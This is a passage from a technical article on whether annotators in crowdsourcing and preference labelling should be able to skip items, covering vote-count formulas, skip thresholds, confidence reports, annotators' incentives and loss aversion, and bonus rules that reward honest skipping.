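| Answers she can judge | 60 | 60 |
| Answers she knows she can't judge | 25 | 10 |
| Persuasive errors | 15 | 30 |
| Skip rate | 25% | 10% |
| Retained accuracy | 78% | 67% |

Her skip rate falls by more than half because 15 answers that she would once have skipped now convince her, and she labels nearly all of them wrongly. A project manager could easily mistake the drop for a sign that she has become more skilled or that the work has become easier. With the early model, skipping raised her accuracy from 71% under forced choice to 78%, but with the later model the gain is only from 65% to 67%.

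The problem can become even harder to see as the model improves. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, an annotator who approves everything has a retained accuracy of 95% and no apparent need to skip, even though she has missed every error and her labels contain no information about which answers are wrong.

A project can check for this by choosing gold questions from the current model's mistakes, especially ones that earlier annotators approved, and recording how many of these wrong answers each annotator rejects, skips and approves. Many skips would suggest that annotators recognise what they don't know, and the project can send those items to someone with more knowledge. Many confident approvals would suggest that annotators find the wrong answers convincing, in which case encouraging them to skip more would probably help little.

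More time or better tools might help with persuasive errors. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could answer the questions that misled evaluators who had only three minutes. The programs that fooled the students each failed at least one test in the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. A student who could run that set would have seen the program fail, even if she had no doubts about it.

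## Are fewer, surer labels worth more than many noisy ones?

A project that pays annotators even when they skip gets fewer labels for its money, so those labels must be accurate enough to make up for the missing ones. Whether they are depends mainly on how much annotators differ in reliability. A few sure labels are worth more than many noisy ones when some annotators know the answer and others are guessing, but when everyone is about equally reliable, the project usually does better to keep every label.

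### How many votes a majority needs

Suppose several annotators answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. If a right vote counts as +1 and a wrong vote as −1, each vote adds $2p-1$ on average, which we can call the margin. An annotator who is right 70% of the time has a margin of 0.4.

After $n$ votes, the right answer should lead by about $n(2p-1)$. Chance moves the total up or down by about $\sqrt{n}$ when $p$ is near 0.5. The majority is reliable once the expected lead is some multiple $z$ of that variation:

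$$n(2p-1) = z\sqrt{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{z^2}{(2p-1)^2}$$

The last column of the table gives the number of votes that makes the majority right at least 95% of the time.

| Chance that a vote is right | $1/(2p-1)^2$ | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 7 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 17 |
| 60% | 25 | 67 |
| 55% | 100 | about 270 |
| 51% | 2,500 | about 6,800 |

Halving the margin by which annotators' accuracy exceeds 50% quadruples the number of votes needed per question. Raising accuracy from 51% to 55% therefore reduces that number by about 6,500, while raising it from 80% to 90% reduces it by four.

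More votes help only if annotators are right more than half the time and make different mistakes. Ten Upwork workers all mislabelled the same 89 news articles, so combining their votes could not correct those errors.

### What a skip has to earn

Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, used this law to work out when an "unsure" option saves money. In their analysis, a skip costs as much as a label, and the project draws workers at random from a crowd with mean accuracy $\mu$. Under forced choice, the number of workers needed grows as $1/(2\mu-1)^2$.

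Now suppose that only workers whose accuracy is at least $T$ answer, and that they make up a share $\eta$ of the crowd. The project needs about $1/(2T-1)^2$ labels, but it has to pay $1/\eta$ workers to get each one. Skipping therefore pays when

$$\eta(2T-1)^2 > (2\mu-1)^2$$

If half the crowd skips, the remaining workers' margin has to be at least 1.41 times the crowd's average margin. If the crowd averages 70% accuracy, those workers have to be right more than 78% of the time.

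Two hypothetical crowds show both outcomes. In the mixed crowd, half the workers guess and half are 90% accurate. In the similar crowd, half are 65% accurate and half 75%. Both crowds have a mean accuracy of 70%, so forced choice works equally well in each. The first three columns of figures give a score for what each paid worker contributes, calculated as in the condition above. Higher scores are better.

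| Crowd | Everyone votes | Weaker half skips | Everyone votes, weighted by known accuracy | Workers needed for 95%, everyone votes | Workers needed for 95%, weaker half skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (50% and 90%) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 17 | 7 |
| Similar (65% and 75%) | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 17 | 20 |

Skipping removes only guesses in the mixed crowd, but in the similar crowd it removes votes that are right 65% of the time, and the project has to hire three more workers to make up for them.

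Weighting keeps those votes but counts them less. When a project knows each worker's accuracy $p$, the best weight for that worker's vote is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (Li, Vempaty and colleagues, 2016) takes this result from earlier work on combining signals. A guesser gets a weight of 0, and the other three kinds of worker get 0.62, 1.10 and 2.20. With these weights, the score is roughly the average of the squared margins, which is never lower than the score from dropping some workers and counting the rest equally.

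The weighted score also shows why variation in accuracy matters. The average of the squared margins exceeds the square of the average margin by the variance of the margins, which is 0.16 in the mixed crowd and 0.01 in the similar one. If everyone had the same accuracy, the variance would be zero, and neither weighting nor skipping could improve on equal votes.

In the similar crowd, skipping would save money if a skip cost less than about 56% of what a label costs. Skipping a pair of long responses probably costs more than that, while skipping a question in a language the annotator doesn't know costs much less.

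Ding and Zhou assume every item is equally difficult, so only the workers differ. In practice, the value of skipping also depends on whether annotators find the same items hard. The annotator from the 1,000 comparisons was 90% accurate on 200 easy pairs and 52.5% accurate on the rest. If all annotators are like this one and find the same 200 pairs easy, perfect skipping leaves the other 800 with no labels. If each instead finds a different random fifth of the pairs easy, every pair gets on average one 90% accurate answer from every five annotators. The score then rises from 0.04 to 0.128, and the project needs about a third as many annotators.

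The condition is only a guide, because Ding and Zhou derive it by comparing two upper bounds on the number of workers needed and dropping the constants. With the constants restored, the bounds for the mixed crowd guarantee 95% accuracy with 48 workers under forced choice and 55 with skipping, which wrongly suggests that skipping wastes money.

### Choosing the threshold

Workers can only skip according to their confidence, so Ding and Zhou have to assume that workers whose accuracy is above the threshold are more likely than others to have confidence above it. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy in the mixed crowd and half the workers skipped, the score would fall from 0.16 to 0.08. In the small tests with real annotators, skip rates predicted accuracy poorly.

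Ding and Zhou add a short unpaid test to screen out the worst workers. Each worker must answer one or more gold questions correctly before starting. With one question, 90% of the good workers in the mixed crowd would pass and 50% of the guessers, so good workers would make up 64% of those who remain. Even with no skipping, the score would rise from 0.16 to 0.26. A project that can test its workers cheaply might get much of the benefit of an "unsure" button without adding one.

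For the threshold itself, Ding and Zhou derive

$$T = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the workers' accuracy. When the variance is small, this is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. More variation means more very accurate workers, so the project can afford to be stricter. The formula gives about 84% for the mixed crowd, which separates the two halves as it should. For the similar crowd it gives about 74%, which would silence the weaker half and waste labels. A project has to check that skipping pays at all before it uses the formula.

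Ding and Zhou give a separate condition that guarantees skipping will reduce the number of workers needed, but it is very strict. The mixed crowd does not meet it, even though skipping cuts the number of workers needed in that case by more than half.

The formula also requires the mean and variance of workers' accuracy, which a project with few gold questions may not know. Ding and Zhou's online rule avoids this by trying different thresholds on successive workers, chosen from ten values between 55% and 100%. If a worker answers at threshold $T$, the rule records a reward of $(2T-1)^2$, and if she skips, it records zero. The average reward for each threshold estimates $\eta(2T-1)^2$. For the next worker, the rule adds a bonus to the averages of thresholds it has tried less often and picks the threshold with the highest total, so that a few unlucky results don't rule out a good threshold.

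The online rule never checks whether the answers are right, so its score estimates can easily be wrong. Suppose every worker feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time. The rule would estimate a score of 0.64 at the 90% threshold, while the true score would be 0.04. This is a serious weakness because people are often wrong about answers they feel sure of.

Ding and Zhou tested their methods only on simulated workers, in three crowds that each had a mean accuracy of 52% but differed in how much accuracy varied among workers. The "unsure" option beat forced choice in all three, and it reduced the number of workers needed most where accuracy varied most. The online rule improved as the number of tasks grew. The paper describes workers as choosing "unsure" when their accuracy was above $T$ or below $1-T$, but this is presumably reversed, since it would make the most accurate workers abstain.

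A skip option works better than forced choice when the crowd's accuracy is this close to chance. At a mean accuracy of 52%, forced choice scores only about 0.002, so even a small share of good workers can beat it.

### What other simulations add

Shah and Zhou simulated skipping before they tried it on Mechanical Turk. They drew workers' accuracy on two-option questions from each of five distributions and had workers skip whenever their confidence was below 75%. The majority vote was more accurate with skipping in all five cases. The gain was largest in a crowd where half the workers guessed and half were always right.

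The score from the two-crowd table explains much of this pattern. In the crowd of guessers and perfect workers, skipping doubles the score from 0.25 to 0.5. When accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the score rises only from 0.25 to 0.28. In another distribution, where most workers are very accurate and mean accuracy is 83%, it rises from 0.44 to 0.48.

These simulated workers knew exactly how accurate they were. Shah and Zhou then let true accuracy vary around confidence with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the results barely changed. This variation was random, so workers were about as likely to be too cautious as too confident. Neither set of simulations included workers who were mostly too confident, as real annotators are on difficult questions.

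Li and colleagues studied skipping in a task that breaks one decision into several yes-or-no questions. Their example is a Hindi consonant that could be any of four similar sounds. Listeners answer one question about whether the consonant is voiced and another about whether a puff of air follows it. An Italian listener may hear the voicing but not the puff of air, because Italian doesn't use the puff to tell consonants apart. She can answer the question about voicing and skip the other, and that answer still rules out two of the four sounds.

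The people running a project rarely know each worker's accuracy, so Li and colleagues weight workers by how many questions they answer. A worker who answers $n$ questions gets a weight of $\mu^{-n}$, where $\mu$ is the average accuracy of the answers given. If $\mu$ is 80%, someone who answers three questions counts about 1.6 times as much as someone who answers one. In simulations, this weighting did much better than an ordinary majority vote in which workers had to guess instead of skipping.

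The advantage came from leaving out the guesses, and probably not from the weights. Li and colleagues drew each simulated worker's accuracy independently of her tendency to skip, so the number of questions she answered was unrelated to how good her answers were. By their formula for large crowds, counting all the given answers equally would have worked at least as well. If workers would otherwise guess on half the questions, skipping those questions doubles the score, as it does in the mixed crowd.

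Weighting by the number of answers also favors what Li and colleagues call greedy workers, who answer every question at random to earn more. A project can keep the weights and tolerate these workers, or discard everyone who answered every question, including honest workers who knew all the answers. Li and colleagues compared the two options, and in one simulated crowd of 15, discarding was better once about a third of the crowd was greedy.

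Discarding workers who answer all three questions works only if honest workers skip often. If they skip half the questions at random, only one in eight answers all three, but real workers can skip far less. At the response rates in the complaints data that Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analysed, between 42% and 91% of honest workers would answer all three, and the project would throw out a large part of its best data.

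Li and Varshney (2017), in *Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers*, propose reducing the weight of workers who answer every question instead of discarding them. In a simulated crowd of 50 workers, seven answered every question at random and seven skipped every question. At an average accuracy of 75%, the new weights count a worker who answers all three questions slightly less than one who answers two. The new weights worked better than the original ones, which did even worse than forced choice with equal votes when many workers answered at random.

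### Asking for confidence instead

Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, concluded that projects should let annotators skip questions and not ask them how confident they are, even though a confidence report provides more information than a skip and preserves the answer.

The conclusion depends on how they choose the weights. They pick those that give the correct class the largest average share of the total, and these weights depend only on how many questions a worker answers, regardless of how many confidence levels are offered. They accept that exact confidence reports would allow the ideal weights, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, but argue that people can't reliably distinguish more than about seven levels.

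A project that doesn't have to use those weights can benefit from much coarser confidence reports. Suppose a crowd's accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and its workers report their confidence correctly.

| What the project collects | Score per worker |
|---|---|
| An answer from everyone, counted equally | 0.25 |
| Answers only from workers who are at least 75% sure | 0.28 |
| An answer from everyone, marked "below 75%" or "75% or more" | 0.31 |
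| An answer from everyone, with exact confidence | 0.33 |

With two confidence levels, the project gets three-quarters of the benefit of exact reports. The more confident answers are 87.5% accurate on average and the others 62.5%, so the more confident answers should get about four times the weight. The skip option effectively sets the lower weight to zero and loses the information in those answers.

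This comparison again assumes that a skip costs as much as a label. If a skip costs less than about four-fifths as much, the skip option is better value than the two confidence levels. Skipping may well save that much time when annotators would otherwise struggle to settle on an answer they don't believe in.

Workers who overstate their confidence are less of a problem when they also give an answer. The project can use gold questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level are right, then weight the answers accordingly. It shouldn't take the reports at face value, even as a guide to the crowd's average accuracy. Li and Varshney estimated that average by treating each report as the midpoint of its level. With four levels, the estimate stayed at 87.5% once the true figure reached 90%, because nearly every answer was in the top level. Estimates from gold questions or agreement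 with the majority were better overall.

### Spending the money on new items

These calculations all concern the accuracy of a single item's label. A project training a model could instead spend the same money on labelling more items once each.

The law of squared margins implies that labels are better used on new items than on repeat votes. If workers are 75% accurate, a majority of three votes is right 84% of the time, which raises the margin from 0.5 to 0.69. But the project has paid for three labels, so the squared margin per label falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The squared margin per label for a majority of three is never more than three-quarters of that for single votes.

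Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, explain when a model can learn from one noisy label per example. Suppose it has to learn that people over 65 count as senior citizens. A model that can only draw one dividing line by age will place it about right even if many labels are wrong, because the errors on either side mostly cancel out. If the model can instead divide ages into any number of groups, it may learn the errors, so it needs cleaner labels.

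One test compared relabelling with single labels on 12 real datasets, using simulated workers who were 55% accurate. For a simple linear classifier, relabelling was better on the five datasets with at least 100 features, where even a linear model is flexible enough to learn labelling errors. Single labels were better on the other seven.

The better choice also depended on worker accuracy and budget. In tests that trained a decision tree on artificial data, relabelling worked better at small budgets, but single labels overtook it at about 60,000 labels when workers were 75% accurate and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. Relabelling lost its advantage sooner with the less accurate workers because combining a few of their votes improves the labels very little, since a majority of three is right only 57% of the time.

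Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022), in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, found even stronger support for single labels. With simulated workers, one label per item was almost always best for classifying images and finding names in text. They suggest that training already works like a majority vote over similar items.

The exception was a pretrained language model fine-tuned on film reviews. Its accuracy changed little whether each review had one label or several. Reward models usually start from pretrained language models too, so this result may be the more relevant one for preference data, although it comes from a single dataset.

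The two studies disagree about how a larger budget affects the choice between single labels and relabelling. Lin and colleagues found that larger budgets favoured single labels, because with enough data the classifier could learn well despite the noise. Shimizu and Wakabayashi found that relabelling reduced accuracy less at larger budgets, because the models had nearly stopped improving with more data. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model and how close it is to its best performance, so a project team would have to test both approaches on its own data.

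Neither study included skipping, but the same law gives a rough estimate of its value when each item gets one label. The number of examples a classifier needs also grows as $1/(2p-1)^2$ in the error bound that Lin and colleagues use, so labels can be scored by multiplying $(2p-1)^2$ by the share of pairs labeled. The annotator who compared 1,000 pairs was 60% accurate under forced choice, which scores 0.04. She scored 0.049 when she kept 400 labels that were 67.5% accurate, but 0.001 when she trusted the polished wrong solutions and kept 400 labels that were 52.5% accurate. Skipping badly can therefore lower the score far more than skipping moderately well raises it.

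The bound assumes that errors are random and that the labelled items are typical of the whole set. Neither is true when annotators skip the hard pairs, so even the small gain from 0.04 to 0.049 could disappear in training.

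## Why do annotators skip too rarely or too often?

An annotator skips too rarely if she labels items when she is less confident than the project requires, and too often if she skips items when she is confident enough. Her skip rate alone doesn't show which she is doing. Suppose a project wants labels only from people who are at least 75% sure. A radiologist who is over 80% sure about every scan skips too often even if she skips only 2% of them. A novice who skips 40% of the scans still skips too rarely if she guesses at another 30%.

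An overconfident annotator can follow the project's threshold for skipping and still get many labels wrong. But annotators also often have reasons, most obviously money, to use a different threshold.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose an annotator earns $g$ for a right answer, loses $l$ for a wrong one and earns $s$ for a skip. If her confidence is $t$, answering earns her $tg - (1-t)l$ on average. As long as a right answer pays more than a wrong one, she earns more by answering than by skipping when

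$$t > \frac{s+l}{g+l}$$

The table applies this to some common schemes. In the two unchecked schemes, annotators earn as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, so their confidence doesn't affect their earnings.

| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Skip | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per label, unchecked, skips unpaid | 1 | 1 | 0 | Always answering |
| Pay per correct label, skips unpaid | 1 | 0 | 0 | Always answering |
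| Same pay for labels and skips, unchecked | 1 | 1 | 1 | No difference, so skipping whenever it saves effort |
| Partial pay for skips | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Answering above 75% confidence |
| Exam with $k$ options and a penalty | 1 | $-1/(k-1)$ | 0 | Answering above $1/k$ |

The exam penalty only cancels the benefit of blind guessing. On a test with five options per question, a student who guesses on five questions gets one right on average and loses a quarter of a point on each of the other four, for a total of zero. If she can rule out even one option, she should answer.

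Effort also changes the threshold. An annotator should answer only when her confidence exceeds $(s+l+e)/(g+l)$, where $e$ is the extra time and trouble of labelling an item rather than skipping it, expressed in the same units as pay. With partial pay for skips, an $e$ of 0.1 raises the threshold from 75% to 85%. If skipping takes more effort, for instance because she has to write an explanation, $e$ is negative, and a value of −0.1 lowers the threshold to 65%.

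### Why workers answer when they should skip

Li and colleagues assume in their model that workers who earn more by answering more questions will attempt some beyond their skill, even when they can skip. An experiment on Mechanical Turk gives this assumption some support.

*Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd* (Lasecki, Homan and Bigham, 2018) asked 111 workers to help describe five deliberately vague images. For each image, a worker could propose a description, vote for one an earlier worker had proposed, or abstain for a guaranteed 2 cents. Proposals and votes paid 4 to 20 cents, but only if the description the worker proposed or voted for got the most votes. Workers abstained in just 12 of 506 recorded choices, or 2.4%.

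The payments gave workers little reason to abstain. Workers lost nothing by voting for a description that failed, so a 20-cent vote paid more on average than abstaining if it had more than a 10% chance of winning. Under every set of prices the researchers tried, a chance above 25% was enough to make the better-paid of the two active choices worthwhile. Even a worker with no idea what the image showed could expect to earn more from a random 20-cent vote than from abstaining if there were fewer than ten descriptions and each was equally likely to win. Lasecki and colleagues warn that higher pay for answers can bring in more bad data as well as more effort.

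In a training round where abstaining paid more than proposing or voting, nobody proposed or voted, so workers did respond to large differences in pay. But the images had no single correct description, so the experiment can't show how many of the 494 proposals and votes should have been skips.

Pay is only part of the explanation. Totakura and colleagues' Upwork workers earned as much for entering 0, meaning "unsure", as for a label, yet they rarely did so. Many were probably overconfident. Workers who weren't reading carefully could also type a random category number as easily as 0, and a column full of zeros might have worried the client.

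A worker's reputation can matter more than the fee for one item. For example, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) accepted only workers on the platform Prolific with a previous approval rate of 99% to 100%. If a worker with 99 approvals out of 100 submissions receives one more rejection, her rate drops to 98%. She then needs 99 approvals in a row to get back to 99% and qualify for tasks with that requirement again.

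An annotator who fears rejection may skip too often or too rarely, depending on what she thinks clients reject. Suppose a label pays 4 cents and a skip pays nothing. If she expects each wrong label to cost her 8 cents in future work, a wrong label loses her a net 4 cents, so she should skip when she is less than 50% confident. If she expects each skip to cost her 8 cents too, she should answer everything. Ghafouri and colleagues' advice not to penalise "unsure" answers therefore only works if annotators believe the project will follow it.

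Quotas can have the same effect as unpaid skips, even on salaried annotators. Someone who has to deliver 200 labels a day gets no closer to that number by skipping. Instructions can discourage skipping more directly, as when Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to minimise "can't tell" answers. Some annotators recruited as experts may also avoid "unsure" because they think it makes them look incompetent, and may choose a tie or a middle grade instead.

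Extra work after a skip is a less obvious deterrent. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes motivated misreporting, in which survey respondents learn that "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start answering "no". In a 2025 talk, Eckman presented unfinished research in which annotators who checked an AI system's carbon emissions figures reported too few errors when they also had to provide the correct figure.

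Requiring annotators to type a reason for each skip might discourage skipping in the same way. The reasons are useful, as they were with Berger and colleagues' translators, but letting annotators pick one from a short list with a single click would probably deter fewer people.

### Do "no opinion" options encourage laziness?

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether a "don't know" option lets people honestly report that they have no opinion or lets them avoid thinking. Choosing it to avoid thinking is an example of satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable response to save effort.

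The most influential evidence for satisficing comes from *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), in which Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys conducted face to face or by telephone around 1990. Offering a no-opinion option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the remaining answers. The option appealed most to people with the least education, which the researchers used as a measure of cognitive skill. They concluded that the option may discourage some people from making the mental effort to report opinions they actually hold.

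The remaining answers were no better, which suggests that the option did not mainly remove random guesses. The people who chose it would apparently have given answers about as good as everyone else's, so the surveys lost data without improving its quality. The equivalent in annotation would be skipping items at random.

Many survey organisations still leave out the option because of this research. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested whether the advice still holds online. They asked 4,810 Americans on Prolific whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and randomly gave some of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could also leave questions blank. After each answer, respondents said how sure they were. The researchers later repeated three of the questions with the conditions reversed, so people who had the option the first time no longer had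 it.

One respondent objected to that reversal. The respondent had first answered "don't know" to a question about the federal estate tax, had learned nothing about it since, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid."

People gave more non-answers when they had the option, especially if they knew little about politics, but satisficing could produce the same pattern. Those who had the option and still gave an opinion were more confident than people who didn't have it. Elkjær and Wlezien count this in favour of their view that many "don't know" answers are sincere. But people who skip to save effort may also have the weakest opinions, so their skipping could also make the remaining answers more confident.

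The effect of a "don't know" option on the balance of opinion is better evidence. Suppose 70% of people who have a view support a policy, but a tenth of respondents have no view and guess. Forcing everyone to answer then gives 68% support, because the guesses pull the result towards 50%. If that tenth did have views like everyone else's and used the option only to avoid effort, support would be 70% with or without it. The option changed Elkjær and Wlezien's estimates on only some issues, generally by one to three points, and the differences were larger where people had less information. So on obscure subjects, at least some people seem to invent an answer when they have no "don't know" option.

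An annotator comparing two explanations of estate tax law could easily be in that position. But unlike a survey, a project can pay her for the label and sometimes check it, so what she gains or loses by skipping depends much more on the project's rules.

### A reassuring claim and its source

Pavlovic and colleagues state flatly that an "unsure" option "does not encourage satisficing". They cite Eckman and colleagues, who call the evidence, which consists of two studies, preliminary.

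Beck and colleagues gave half of their annotators a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels was no different. The option didn't lead to mass skipping, but so few people used it that even lazy skipping could have changed any label's share by only about three percentage points. The unchanged distribution also doesn't show that the annotators worked just as hard.

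In the other study, Bassignana and Plank let annotators flag uncertainty when identifying relations between entities in text. Annotators used the flag more for some genres, and a model also made worse predictions on those genres, which suggests that the flags reflected difficulty. The study doesn't show whether offering the flag changed how much effort annotators made, because it had no comparison group without the flag.

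Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 people to label images of handwritten and artificially blended digits. For each image, annotators had to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Unlike a skip button, "unsure" didn't shorten the task, since annotators still had to give ten answers. The researchers excluded data from anyone who failed one of three attention checks.

An "unsure" answer still counted as a vote for a label, with the same weight as "yes" in one version of the data and half the weight in the other. The researchers then rescaled each person's votes to add up to one. An annotator who answered "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 would split her vote evenly in the first version and two to one in favor of 1 in the second. If she answered "unsure" to 7 and "no" to everything else, her whole vote would go to 7 in both versions.

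Annotators seemed to use the "unsure" option sensibly. For an average MNIST image, a standard handwritten digit, 14% of annotators chose "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for the more ambiguous blended digits. But the researchers did not test what happens without an "unsure" option, and they used their claim about satisficing only to help justify the design.

Krosnick and colleagues' result and Pavlovic and colleagues' result could easily both be true. A household respondent can avoid thinking about a question by saying "no opinion", but Pavlovic and colleagues' annotators had no similar way to avoid the effort. A preference project with a normal skip button is closer to the household survey, especially if it pays for skips and each pair takes several minutes to read.

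An annotator who wants to save effort may not skip. If nobody checks her work, she can pick a random response just as quickly, and a label attracts less attention than a skip. A low skip rate is therefore weak evidence that annotators are working hard. Gold questions, which have known answers, make random labels risky, so skipping becomes the safer way to avoid work. When a project adds them, annotators who were guessing may start to skip instead.

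To look for signs of this, projects can record how long annotators spend on each screen, as Eckman and colleagues recommend and many surveys do. Someone who skips a 6,000-character pair after two seconds has not read it. Eckman and colleagues also note that survey respondents may give more "don't know" answers as they tire. If a project shows items in random order and the skip rate rises steadily through the session, the items themselves can't be the reason. The annotators may be getting tired, or they may be learning to recognise what they don't know.

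Eckman and colleagues suggest reminding people who often answer "don't know" that the task is important. A project should not send such reminders based on skip rates alone, because they could pressure an honest annotator with little relevant knowledge into guessing. Messages about speed seem safer. In surveys, telling people they were answering too fast slowed them down without making them quit.

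Some annotators may skip good pairs even after reading them carefully. Li and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were more likely to make no choice when several options were attractive but none was easy to justify as the best. For example, an annotator comparing two well-written apologies might slightly prefer one but still press "can't tell" because she couldn't defend her choice.

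### Equal knowledge, different skip rates

On exams that penalize wrong answers, two people who know the same amount can skip at different rates. Suppose two students take a test with five options per question and a quarter-point penalty for each wrong answer. On 12 questions, each can rule out two options but has no idea which of the other three is right. Answering all 12 would earn two points on average, because four right answers would earn four points and eight wrong ones would lose two.

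One student answers all 12 questions. Losing a point bothers the other student as much as gaining 2.25 points would please her, so the 0.25-point penalty for a wrong answer feels like 0.56 points. She would need to be 36% confident to feel that answering is worthwhile. She is only 33% confident, so she leaves all 12 blank and scores two points less on average than the first student. A teacher who took the blanks as a sign of ignorance would underestimate what she knows.

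Annotators who dislike risk can skip too often when skips earn partial pay. If a skip pays 0.75, an annotator who is 80% sure of her answer would earn an average of 0.80 by answering, but she may prefer the certain 0.75. Skip rates in a team then partly reflect how people feel about risk, so a project that treats frequent skippers as its least knowledgeable annotators may be wrong about some of them.

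Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, tried to predict how far such feelings would shift the threshold. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes how people judge risky choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

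In the model, a right answer to a gold question multiplies the worker's bonus by $1/T$, where $T$ is the project's desired confidence threshold for answering. A wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero, and a skip leaves it unchanged. If $T$ is 75% and a worker expects a bonus of 30 cents, a right answer raises it to 40 cents. She risks 30 cents to gain 10, which is a fair bet at exactly 75% confidence.

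To a worker in the model, a gain of $x$ is worth $x^\delta$ and a loss of $x$ feels like $-\beta x^\delta$. She also replaces each probability $t$ with a distorted weight:

$$w(t) = \frac{t^\alpha}{\left(t^\alpha + (1-t)^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}}$$

She answers when the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss. The size of the bonus cancels out, which leaves

$$\frac{t}{1-t} > \beta^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{T}{1-T}\right)^{\delta/\alpha}$$

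The published formula also puts the exponent $\delta/\alpha$ on $\beta$, which doesn't follow from the model's definitions, but the difference is small. The next table uses $\alpha$ = 0.69, $\beta$ = 2.25 and $\delta$ = 0.88, which Geng and colleagues take from earlier experiments by Tversky and colleagues. The middle column sets $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 1, which leaves only the stronger reaction to losses.

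| Threshold the project wants | Threshold with loss aversion only | Threshold in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 76% |
| 60% | 77% | 84% |
| 75% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |

In the model, workers skip far more often than intended. A worker who is 90% sure should answer when the threshold is 75%, but she skips because she gives more weight to losing her bonus than to gaining it. The extra skipping isn't always harmful. In one simulation with 30 workers and a threshold of 60%, a crowd without these biases classified 84% of objects correctly, and some biased crowds did better. The threshold may have been too low for that crowd.

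Geng and colleagues also consider spammers, who answer yes-or-no questions at random. When $T$ is above 50%, a spammer who understands the bonus should skip every question, because each guess has an even chance of wiping out the bonus and a correct guess less than doubles it. Loss aversion should make skipping even more attractive. Geng and colleagues get this condition backwards when they write that loss-averse spammers answer everything if the threshold is high, since their own main result implies that these spammers would skip. Their simulations still include spammers who answer everything. Such people surely exist, but they probably haven't worked out how the bonus works or don't care about it.

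The study included no crowd workers, so it didn't test whether the model describes their behavior. The model also requires workers to understand the payment rule, and Shah and Zhou doubt that they can. The low skip rates in Lasecki and colleagues' experiment and on Upwork don't refute the model, because those workers had no bonus to lose.

The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study did have money at stake, and those who faced the larger fine gave fewer answers. But a larger fine would also have led students with no special dislike of losses to answer less often, so the result doesn't show that loss aversion was the cause.

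A direct test could copy their design. Workers would first answer every question and state their confidence, then decide which answers to submit under the bonus rule. The researchers could find the confidence level at which each worker starts to submit answers and compare it with $T$. If most workers started near 93% when $T$ was 75%, that would be strong evidence for the model. If they started near 75%, or submitted almost everything, lowering the threshold to compensate for loss aversion would leave a project with guesses it didn't want.

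## Can pay be designed so that annotators skip when they should?

Pay can be designed this way, at least in theory, for questions with a known right answer. Shah and Zhou found a payment rule under which a worker maximizes her expected pay by skipping every question on which her confidence is below the project's threshold and answering the rest. They also proved that no other rule does this if the project pays no bonus to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong. But the proofs depend on assumptions about workers that don't always hold, and many preference pairs have no right answer on which to base pay.

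### A bonus that grows or disappears

Geng and colleagues used this rule in their model. The worker receives a fixed fee plus a bonus. Each gold question multiplies the bonus by $1/T$ if she is right, leaves it unchanged if she skips and reduces it to zero if she is wrong, where $T$ is the project's threshold. The bonus never goes below zero, so the rule also suits platforms that don't let clients fine workers.

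With one gold question and a starting bonus of $b$, a worker with confidence $p$ keeps $b$ if she skips and expects $p \times b/T$ if she answers. Answering therefore pays more exactly when $p > T$.

With several gold questions, the expected bonus is the starting amount multiplied by $p/T$ for each one she answers, provided that her chances of being right on different questions are independent. Answering a gold question therefore raises the expected bonus if her confidence $p$ is above $T$ and lowers it if $p$ is below $T$, in which case she should skip. She doesn't know which questions are gold, but the same choices are best whichever ones are.

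Shah and Zhou give an example with a threshold of 1/2 and three gold questions. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, up to 80 cents. Suppose a worker's confidence on the three questions is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If she answers only the first, she expects 18 cents. Adding the 0.6 question multiplies this by 1.2, to 21.6 cents. Adding the 0.4 question multiplies that by 0.8, to 17.3 cents, so she should skip it.

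As under Chow's rule, a threshold of 1/2 gives a worker a reason to skip only when a question has more than two options, so a project that compares pairs of responses needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 and the same maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 80 × 0.75³, or 33.75 cents. A worker who skips everything keeps that amount. If she guesses on every pair instead, she has a one-in-eight chance of earning 80 cents, so her expected bonus is 10 cents.

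### Why only one rule works

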